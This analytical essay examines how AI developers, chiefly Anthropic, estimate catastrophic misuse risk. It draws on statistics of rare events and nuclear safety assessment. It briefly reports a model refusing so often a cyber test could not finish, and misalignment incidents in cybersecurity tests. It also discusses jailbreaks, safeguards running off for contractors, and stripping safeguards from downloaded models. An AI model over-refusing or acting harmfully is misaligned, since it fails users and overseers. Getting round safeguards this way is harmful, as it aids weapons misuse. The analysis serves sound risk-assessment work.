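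These numbers seem to cover the whole threat, while the "low" rating covers what Anthropic's models add to it. The whole threat could be large. COVID-19 reduced world output by about $14 trillion by 2024, according to a study Anthropic cited in February. A weapon that did only that much damage would have an expected cost of $70 million a year at the low end and $28 billion at the high end. Anthropic doesn't say how much of this its models could account for and still be rated "low".

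### A safeguard that was not running

In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges without the classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with little screening. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging, so nothing alerted Anthropic to the gap.

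Anthropic then used a newer model to search the transcripts for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, all but 62 of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The search could have missed dangerous content that the model didn't recognize, but Anthropic's conclusion that the gap probably did no harm seems reasonable.

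The gap is a bigger problem for the February rating. In the February report, Anthropic described exemptions from the filters for up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company and a few hundred other users, not counting government staff with security clearances. The contractors were about five times as numerous, and the analysis left them out. Anthropic now says the risk in February was "low", not "very low", and that the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. It has already found a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained an access key that let them use the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview, also without the filters, for about two weeks.

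A numerical model would have missed the contractors too, but it would have given Anthropic a way to work out how much they mattered. Righetti's estimates for lone attackers allow a rough attempt. Suppose all 50,000 contractors were science graduates, the models crossed both of his capability thresholds, and the contractors were no more likely than other graduates to attempt an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic is then

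50,000 × 0.06 per million × 11% × 26% × 20% ≈ 1 in 58,000.

Applying the interval ratios from his baseline gives a range of about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 2,400. The gap by itself could therefore have exceeded the 1 in 10,000 limit, though it probably didn't. The result depends mostly on who the contractors were. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. If one such person had, the first two numbers in the formula would both be 1, and the probability would be about 1 in 175.

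### The width of a word

Mowshowitz knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", so people can rate the same arguments differently. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the risk that a model itself acts harmfully) from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but added that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. According to The Next Web, senior staff disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz leans toward "medium" after reading the same arguments.

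The scale is also coarse because one rating can cover risks of different sizes. Anthropic applies each of its February weapons ratings both to the risk that its own models add and to the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second risk should be several times larger, since there are several developers. If the same rating fits both, a severalfold change in risk may not be enough to move a rating by one step.

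Thresholds expressed in words can also change. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic said its models might provide significant help but didn't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who sees a risk described as "low" can't tell whether the risk has changed or only the standard.

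### Right answers on thin evidence

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a different part of the February report, on the risk that AI could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but its own tests and the months since the model's release had provided better evidence. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds the conclusion inadequately supported.

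Outside reviewers reached a similar verdict on the biological assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, a later model. Anthropic had concluded that the model couldn't replace the specialists a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. The reviewers agreed that this conclusion was probably right, but objected that it depended on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Even if all three agreed, as many as 63% of similar experts could disagree.

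They also thought one automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, might understate the model's ability. The model had a computing budget of about $50, while the human participants had two to three hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at a specialist's pay. Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although other organizations had tested a near-final version for other risks.

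Both sets of reviewers accepted the rating but criticized the evidence for it. They could do both partly because the ratings are so broad. A claim that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 would have been much harder to accept on the same evidence.

### From a red-team test to added risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* compared what developers had published about their safeguards. It found that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had provided decent evidence, but "not a full valid safety case", and that Google DeepMind had provided almost no information. Even good evidence that safeguards are hard to evade doesn't show how much risk remains.

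In 2025, Joshua Clymer and colleagues worked through that missing step for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer hires a red team, testers who act as attackers, and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It enters the result into an "uplift model", along with estimates of how many people would attempt an attack, how much effort they would put in, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without AI. The added risk is the expected harm with the AI system minus the expected harm without it. Safeguards lower this risk because the extra effort makes some attackers give up. The developer keeps testing after release so it can respond if the safeguards become easier to evade.

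A simplified version, using Righetti's estimate that half of would-be attackers give up whenever the required time doubles, shows how such a model works. Suppose a project takes T days with unrestricted AI and needs n answers, and the safeguards add t days of work per answer. The share of attackers who persist despite the safeguards is then

T / (T + nt)

If the project takes 30 days and needs 100 answers, and the red team spends 0.3 days on each, the safeguards double the total time and half of the attackers give up. For 90% to give up, each answer would have to take 2.7 days. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the time per answer falls to almost zero for everyone and the safeguards stop helping.

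The test measures only t. The developer still needs expert judgment to estimate the length of the project, the number of answers, the number of attackers, their patience and the harm they would cause. More red-teaming would not narrow those estimates, and the measured t may also be too high. Anthropic offers testers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has more than 100 active testers a month, yet Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute finds jailbreaks much more effectively than the company's other sources.

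### Government institutes and open models

The UK AISI's publications contain few estimates of harm. Its results for the Zero Energy test range, for instance, are success rates, times and costs, not annual probabilities of an attack. *Our Research Agenda* lists "frameworks for relating model evaluations to real world risks" as part of AISI's cyber work. But AISI says it can't publish all of its methods, and the agenda leaves out its work on biology and chemistry. AISI shares findings with the British and American governments and their security agencies, so officials may have estimates that outsiders can't examine.

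CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, likewise reports on capabilities and safeguards. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the cybercrime models, also tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model was only a few months behind leading American models on cyber and biological tasks and refused none of SaferAI's tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

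These findings are inputs to a risk estimate, and they show a limit on what any one company's safeguards can achieve. CAISI notes that people who run a downloaded model on their own machines can get around its safeguards. In the simplified safety case, suppose a freely available model would let attackers finish the project in 45 days instead of 30, with no safeguards to evade. Anyone who would need more than 45 days with the restricted model would switch to the freely available one, so the share of attackers who persist can't fall below 30/45, or two thirds, however good the restricted model's safeguards are. A developer could truthfully say that its own model added very little risk even if the total risk stayed high.

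### Words or numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. Anthropic calls the threat from novel weapons "inherently uncertain", and a single figure such as 0.01% would hide the 400-fold range behind it. Officials might also mistake that figure for a measurement, a concern Narayanan and Kapoor raise about forecasts of extinction. A verbal rating at least leads readers to the reasons for it, and METR found the weak points in Anthropic's case without a number.

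But a regulator can't compare "very low" with a limit of one in ten thousand, or add up the ratings of several companies. Suppose five developers each add a risk of 1 in 30,000 a year, and each calls it very low. Together they add about 1 in 6,000, which is above the limit even though each developer's risk is below it. Verbal ratings also make it hard to say how much the contractors' unfiltered access mattered, beyond moving the rating by one step.

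A wide range avoids both problems. Anthropic's range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 is too wide to be mistaken for a precise estimate, and because Anthropic showed the steps behind it, Mowshowitz could say which steps he disputed and in which direction. Anthropic could also publish a range and the steps behind it for known weapons and for cyberattacks, where it has more evidence.

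## What statistics allows when the event has never happened

Nobody has ever used a weapon much more damaging than COVID-19, so Anthropic had to base its range for that risk on judgments. The only direct evidence is that the event hasn't happened. Probability theory can measure exactly how strong that evidence is, and it tells us very little about whether the risk is below a limit of one in ten thousand per year.

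### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p every year, and the years are independent. The chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, statisticians look for the value that would have given the quiet record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

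p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n years, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n. At any higher probability, the event would have had more than a 95% chance of occurring in that time. Bounding the annual probability at 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 years without an event. The approximation is rough for short records. For ten years without an event, it gives 30%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives 26%.

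Ten years without an event also provide almost no evidence about whether the annual risk is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The chance of seeing no event in ten years is 99.9% at the lower risk and 99.0% at the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of the lower risk only to 50.2%.

A single event within ten years would show with 95% confidence that the annual risk was above 0.5%, fifty times the limit. One event can therefore refute a claim of safety quickly, while confirming the claim can take thousands of years without an event.

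Carmakers can collect evidence faster by running many cars at once, but a worldwide annual risk provides only one observation a year. According to *Certified Control* (2021), it would take 275 million miles of driving to show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers, whose rate is about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven 20 million miles at the time.

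### Years that are not comparable

The rule of three assumes that p stays the same, which is implausible when developers release more capable models every few months. If the risk changes, n years without an event limit only the expected number of events over the whole period, which is below three with 95% confidence. If the expected number per year doubles annually, the latest year accounts for about half of the total. It could therefore have up to 1.5 expected events, which means a 78% chance of at least one. A longer record wouldn't help, because the early years contribute almost nothing to the total. Even if the risk grew by only 10% a year, the upper bound on the chance of an event in the latest year could never fall below about 24%.

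*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, new data and new tools among the changes that can invalidate earlier evidence, and recommends comparing each version of a system with the one before. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) turns such a comparison into a calculation for self-driving cars. If an assessor has good reason to believe that driving in spring and summer is no riskier than in autumn and winter, evidence from the colder months reduces the new evidence required. It is harder to believe that a new frontier model is no riskier than the last one, because it is usually better at the tasks that worry risk modelers. An assessor would need evidence that better safeguards make up for the added capability.

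Even if a new system is certainly better than the one it replaces, an assessor can't just reuse the old estimate. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that doing so can be too optimistic. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance that the old system fails in half of all years, and otherwise it never fails. The new system is better, because there is a 1% chance that it fails in only one year out of 20, and otherwise it never fails. After the new system has run for ten years without failing, an assessor who started from the old system's odds would estimate next year's risk of failure at 1 in 200,000. The correct figure is 1 in 3,300. A system that fails every other year would almost certainly have failed within ten years, but one that fails every 20 years could easily have run that long without failing.

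*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a rule from software testing under which testers keep a failure in the record after a fix and assume that the fix changed nothing. This is more cautious than restarting the count from zero, as developers may be tempted to do after patching a jailbreak.

### Software that must almost never fail

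Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago, because critical flight software must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated at NASA how long it would take to demonstrate a similar standard by testing, a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. One computer with that failure probability would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

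They also considered extrapolation. As programmers find and fix faults, the failure rate falls, and a fitted curve can predict when it will be low enough. For six test programs, the curves implied that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving a further time t at

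t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of running for another ten. If the formula behind this result applied to catastrophes, the chance of one in the coming year would be 1/(t₀ + 1), where t₀ is the number of years without one. That chance would fall to 1 in 10,000 after 9,999 years. The rule of three requires about three times as long, 30,000 years, because it gives a 95% upper bound instead of a single best estimate.

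A developer's good record with earlier products is limited evidence that its next one will be reliable. If all ten of its previous systems met a reliability target, similar reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it, but only if the systems are alike in every way that matters.

The same limit came up in a real case at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the plant's protection software was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. In the early 1990s, experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware system as a backup, and later testing supported the weaker claim. Showing that the failure rate is at most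 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, compared with about 46,000 for the original target.

None of this sets a universal limit. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini objected to colleagues who credited them with a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The level anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers now allow far more simulated testing, but the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation is accurate. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore likewise concluded that quantification is feasible in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case.

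### Starting from a prior belief

Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies to an observer who starts with no knowledge of the risk. Bayesian methods let an assessor start from a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown risk based on other evidence, and update it as each year passes without an event. A prior that favors very low risks reduces the number of years required, but few people can justify the exact shape of a whole distribution.

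Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor, who states only one belief, such as 99% confidence that the annual probability is below 1 in 100,000. The method then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with this belief.

Let y be the claimed level (0.00001) and x the remaining doubt (0.01). Before any quiet years, the worst prior puts the 99% exactly at y and the other 1% on certain disaster. The probability of an event in the next year is then x + y − xy, or about 1%, which is a hundred times the limit. A quiet year rules out certain disaster, so the worst case moves to some lower risk z. After n quiet years, Bishop and colleagues show that the probability of an event in the next year is at most

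[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

where z takes whatever value makes the result largest. That value is roughly 1/(n + 1), a risk low enough to have stayed hidden for n years and high enough to matter. For n = 41, z is about 2.4%, and a risk of that size has a 37% chance of producing 41 quiet years. The bound is then approximately

0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.024 ≈ 0.0001

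An assessor with this prior therefore needs 41 years without an event to put the risk at 1 in 10,000. The table applies the same formula to other levels of confidence.

| Prior confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 | Quiet years needed to support 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 4 |
| 99% | 41 |
| 90% | About 440 |
| 50% | About 3,100 |

The result depends mostly on the prior. In the 41-year case, almost 90% of the final figure comes from the 1% doubt, so the result is only as good as the reasons for being 99% confident. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that confidence in a self-driving car could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can check by conventional means, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Nobody can check a population of potential attackers by those means.

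Among the estimates for AI misuse, Righetti's come closest to such a prior. His baseline implies about 97% confidence that the annual risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic that kills more than 100 million people is below 1 in 100,000, but only if his assumed distribution of deaths is right. The baseline also leaves out AI, and applying it to risk with AI would require the 41 years to be comparable to years in which attackers have AI.

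The bound also never falls below y, however long the record without an event. Bishop and colleagues can remove this floor by allowing for a chance that the software has no faults, but it is hard to believe that the risk of misuse could be zero. The formula also treats each trial as independent, and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

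### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can give a far lower figure than any quiet record could support, such as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind the calculation is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

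Suppose an argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the annual risk would be 1% if the argument were wrong. The last term is then 1 in 10,000, so the total can't fall below the limit even if the calculated risk is zero.

A 1% chance of a serious error is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's 30 or so steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

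Two researchers noticed a flaw in the Brookhaven argument after the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original.

Models of AI risk probably have a higher error rate than this. Two of SaferAI's nine cybercrime models showed AI reducing losses, a result that was at least partly a mistake. If a model has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, the risk in the flawed case must be below 1 in 2,000 for the total to stay under the limit.

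An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that when the calculated figure is close to zero, almost any correction raises it. Suppose a model of epidemics has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the best available figure is the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys. If the model's own result is one in a million, the combined estimate is 0.03%, or three times the limit. If its result is 3%, the combined estimate is 2.7%. Allowing for error can easily overturn a finding that a risk is below the limit, but it hardly affects a finding that the risk is far above it.

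P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails, is the hardest number to defend. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it should be for colliders, and a physicist could reply that a mistake in one proof of safety doesn't make the end of the world at all likely. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The formula makes that exponent irrelevant, but replacing it with another estimate requires a guess at P(X | not A). For AI misuse, surveys and past plots provide some basis for that guess.

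Critics have also objected that, by this argument, no action would be allowed, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to a catastrophe, so dropping it is no more suspect than not dropping it. There are plausible mechanisms by which AI misuse could cause one. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own paper. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

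The best way to lower the floor is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the event had a 1% chance of happening when both are wrong, this would add only one in a million to the total risk. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider combines arguments in this way. Physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep an electric charge that would have made similar ones from space dangerous too, and that fast-growing ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

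Arguments about AI risk are rarely this independent. The reviewers of Righetti's model had read his estimates before giving their own, and different groups' cyber models use the same benchmarks and scale of attackers. If a second argument fails in half of the cases where the first does, the floor falls only from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000.

### How many forecasts would settle it

If events that a forecaster gave a 1 in 10,000 chance happened about that often, that record would in principle justify trusting the forecasts, whatever the reasoning behind them. But checking this would take too many questions to be practical.

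Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 on each of many unrelated questions, and the true frequency is either that or 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, 3,000 questions without a single event would exclude the higher frequency with 95% confidence. But even if the forecaster were perfectly calibrated, 3,000 questions would produce 0.3 events on average, so the forecaster would have a 26% chance of failing the test because at least one event occurred. Butler and Finelli describe the same trade-off in product testing, between accepting a bad system and rejecting a good one. Asking more questions and allowing a few events can make a good forecaster less likely to fail without making a bad one more likely to pass.

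| Questions | Events allowed | Chance of passing if the true frequency is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of failing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 3% |

A test needs about 6,300 resolved questions to keep both errors below 5%. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 would take about 63,000. AIRO's forecast of a 0.01% chance of catastrophe within 12 months resolves once a year. Parry and colleagues used 12 questions for their accuracy ranking.

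A forecasting group could test its forecasters on thousands of questions about rarer kinds of accident, crime or equipment failure and have a result within a few years. The questions would have to be unrelated, since a hundred questions that all depend on one recession provide little more evidence than one question. Even then, forecasters who did well might not do as well at predicting attacks that nobody has attempted.

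### Multiplying probabilities that can be measured

The main way to estimate the chance of an event too rare to observe is to break it into steps, measure the chance of each step, and multiply. A lottery operator can calculate the chance of a jackpot this way, using the chances of individual draws from a machine it has tested, without waiting for jackpots to occur. Similarly, if an attack has four steps, each with an easily measured 10% chance of success, its overall chance is 1 in 10,000.

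With 100 trials of each of the four steps, the standard error of each rate is about 30% of its value. If the errors are independent, the upper end of the 90% interval for the product of the rates is about 7 times the lower end. Testing whole attacks would take about 28,000 trials to reach the same precision, compared with 400 for testing the steps separately.

As in the phishing example, multiplying average rates gives too low an answer if the steps share a cause, and with more steps the error can be far larger. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 55% of the time, while the rest succeed 5% of the time. Every step, tested on a random sample of attackers, has an average success rate of exactly 10%. But the chance that a random attacker completes all four is

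0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0092

or about 1 in 110. Perfect measurements of the separate steps would give an answer about 90 times too low.

Software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote several versions of a program, the versions would fail independently, so a majority vote among them would almost never be wrong. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

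A short test can easily miss a link between the failures of different software versions. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about 3 times in 100 million hours. Even if the real rate were once in 100,000 hours, over 300 times higher, a year of testing would probably show no joint failures.

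The remedy is to measure each step only among attackers who have completed the steps before it. But of 10,000 people who start, about 1,000 might reach the second step, 100 the third and 10 the fourth, so the study still needs the large sample. Researchers can avoid needing so many people if they know what the steps have in common. In the example above, they could test skilled and unskilled people separately and calculate a chance of success for each group. They would still have to estimate how many attackers are skilled.

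The list of pathways must also be complete. In 1954, leading American weapons designers working with well-understood physics expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Anthropic's February analysis of who could get around its biological filters also had an omission: it left out about 50,000 contractors.

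Littlewood and Strigini describe handling such omissions cautiously by estimating the chance that an assumption is false and counting every such case as a failure. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would then require more than 99.99% confidence that the list is complete. If 300 incidents in a row followed paths already on the list, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such incidents follow unlisted paths. This is only a partial check, because the paths to a catastrophe may differ from the paths to an ordinary incident.

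Near misses (attempts that pass some steps and then fail) provide the best evidence on whether the steps fit together as the model assumes. Ord and colleagues recommend a similar check, comparing a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters with what happens. Suppose attackers reach some intermediate stage about once a year. Ten years of records would give an interval for that frequency whose upper end is about three times its lower end. If the model puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, it must also put the chance of getting from that stage to the end at about 1 in 10,000, and estimating that chance requires experiments on the later steps.

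The records must show where each attempt stopped and why. A similar problem arises in self-driving cars, where a safety monitor can brake unnecessarily or miss a real danger. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs that count failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

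Cybercrime comes closest to meeting these conditions, because attempts are common and many leave traces at each stage. Known attempts at biological attacks are too few to show how the steps depend on each other or whether the list of pathways is complete.

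## How nuclear engineers and insurers estimate rare disasters

Nuclear engineers have much of the evidence that is missing for biological attacks, and they routinely publish risk estimates near 1 in 10,000 per year. In the 1950s, such estimates looked impossible. After polling experts in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). But it admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

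### From pumps and valves to a melted core

Fifteen years later the commission paid for a proper attempt. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people for three years, at a cost of some $4 million. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which most people call by its report number, WASH-1400. (The NRC, or Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had just taken over as the US regulator.)

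Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backward to the parts and people that could have caused it. Data on pumps, valves, operator errors and maintenance errors then give the chance that the system fails, even if the whole system never has. The yearly frequency of core damage is the sum over all the starting events:

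F = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + … + fₙqₙ

where f is how often a starting event happens and q is the chance that the safety systems then fail to protect the core.

In an invented example, suppose a pipe bursts once in 500 years. Emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, each with a 2% chance, or if their shared water supply fails, with a 0.1% chance. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that cooling fails is about 0.04% + 0.1% = 0.14%, and the core melts this way about once in 360,000 years. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the chance that cooling fails rises to about 0.33% and the core melts about once in 150,000 years, even though each pump is as reliable as before.

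WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt, across all accident paths, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that is a 1 in 200 chance of one somewhere in the country each year. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant, and only about 1 in 170 would kill more than ten people soon afterward. The worst accident in the study, with 3,300 early deaths, had a probability of about one in a billion because it also required a very large release, bad weather and wind blowing toward a crowded area. The team argued that the danger from sabotage was small but did not quantify it.

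### Error bounds that were too narrow

The team thought its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. For core melt, that gives a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000, an interval ratio of 25. Given the team's own error range, the study hadn't shown that the risk was below 1 in 10,000.

After heavy criticism, the NRC asked seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but called the error bounds "greatly understated". They couldn't say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The study's team had little data for many parts and no good way to handle common causes of failure such as earthquakes, which shake the whole plant at once. On the other hand, the study gave operators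 no credit for improvising, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975.

Defenders of fault trees had pointed to 50 cases in which the predicted failure rate was within a factor of four of the observed one. Lewis and colleagues noted that these were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on one part with a known failure rate. They also thought it impossible in principle to prove that a set of fault trees is complete. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt is well below the limit set by experience.

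The industry disagreed about the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a contractor's defense of earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the WASH-1400 mean was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found that the error bars were 13 times too small, so both sides agreed that the study had overstated its precision.

The commissioners accepted the Lewis report and told their staff to be careful with such calculations. Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania occurred. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) recounts that the accident restored WASH-1400's reputation, because WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small coolant leaks and operator error. Lewis's group had complained the year before that the regulator's priorities did not reflect those findings. WASH-1400's method had correctly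 identified a weak point, even though its error bounds were wrong.

By 1990 the NRC had repeated the exercise for five plants in NUREG-1150, with better data and far more computing power. The chapter on core damage in the NRC's *Perspectives and Uses* gives 90% intervals whose upper bounds are about 10 to 100 times their lower bounds. After fifteen years of work, the intervals were not reliably narrower than the ratio of 25 that Lewis's group rejected, though they probably reflected the uncertainty better. Analysts had also found types of failure that earlier analysts missed. Leaking pump seals alone raised the estimated frequency of small coolant leaks at the Surry plant in Virginia tenfold, although the plant's total risk fell because its owner had connected the safety systems of its two reactors.

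The NRC advises caution with any estimated core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per year, because the models leave out some events. But when the top of the uncertainty interval is 100 times the bottom, it is about 10 times the central estimate. The central estimate must therefore be below 1 in 100,000, where the NRC advises caution, for the whole interval to fall below 1 in 10,000.

### Twenty thousand reactor-years

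People have been able to check reactor estimates, which is a great advantage over the AI risk models. When Rasmussen's team finished WASH-1400, commercial and military reactors had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. By the rule of three, that showed only that such accidents were rarer than about 1 in 670 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, that should have produced about one core melt.

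Reactor cores have melted in three accidents at large power plants: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactors melted after a single tsunami. The accident rate depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three.

| What to count | Events | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,600 |
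| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,900 |
| Accidents worldwide, without Chernobyl | 2 | 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 3,200 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 97,000 to 1 in 1,100 |

Each row is defensible. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design quite unlike the water-cooled American reactors in WASH-1400. The three Fukushima meltdowns shared a cause, so treating them as independent makes the interval in the second row too narrow. However, a rate per reactor should include all three. Counting small experimental and military reactors as well would add several earlier accidents, including one that killed three operators in Idaho in 1961.

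Choices like these mattered even more at the start. Lewis's group counted about 300 reactor-years for the largest commercial reactors and 2,000 for naval ones, whose relevance it questioned. The accident at Three Mile Island soon afterward implied a rate of about 1 in 300 per reactor-year without the naval reactors and 1 in 2,300 with them. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction* (1981) tested the study against American reactors, the world's reactors, and the world's plus the US Navy's, and concluded that the study could not have underestimated the probability of a core melt. Engineers did not learn how much of the Three Mile Island core had melted until a few years later, when they could inspect the inside.

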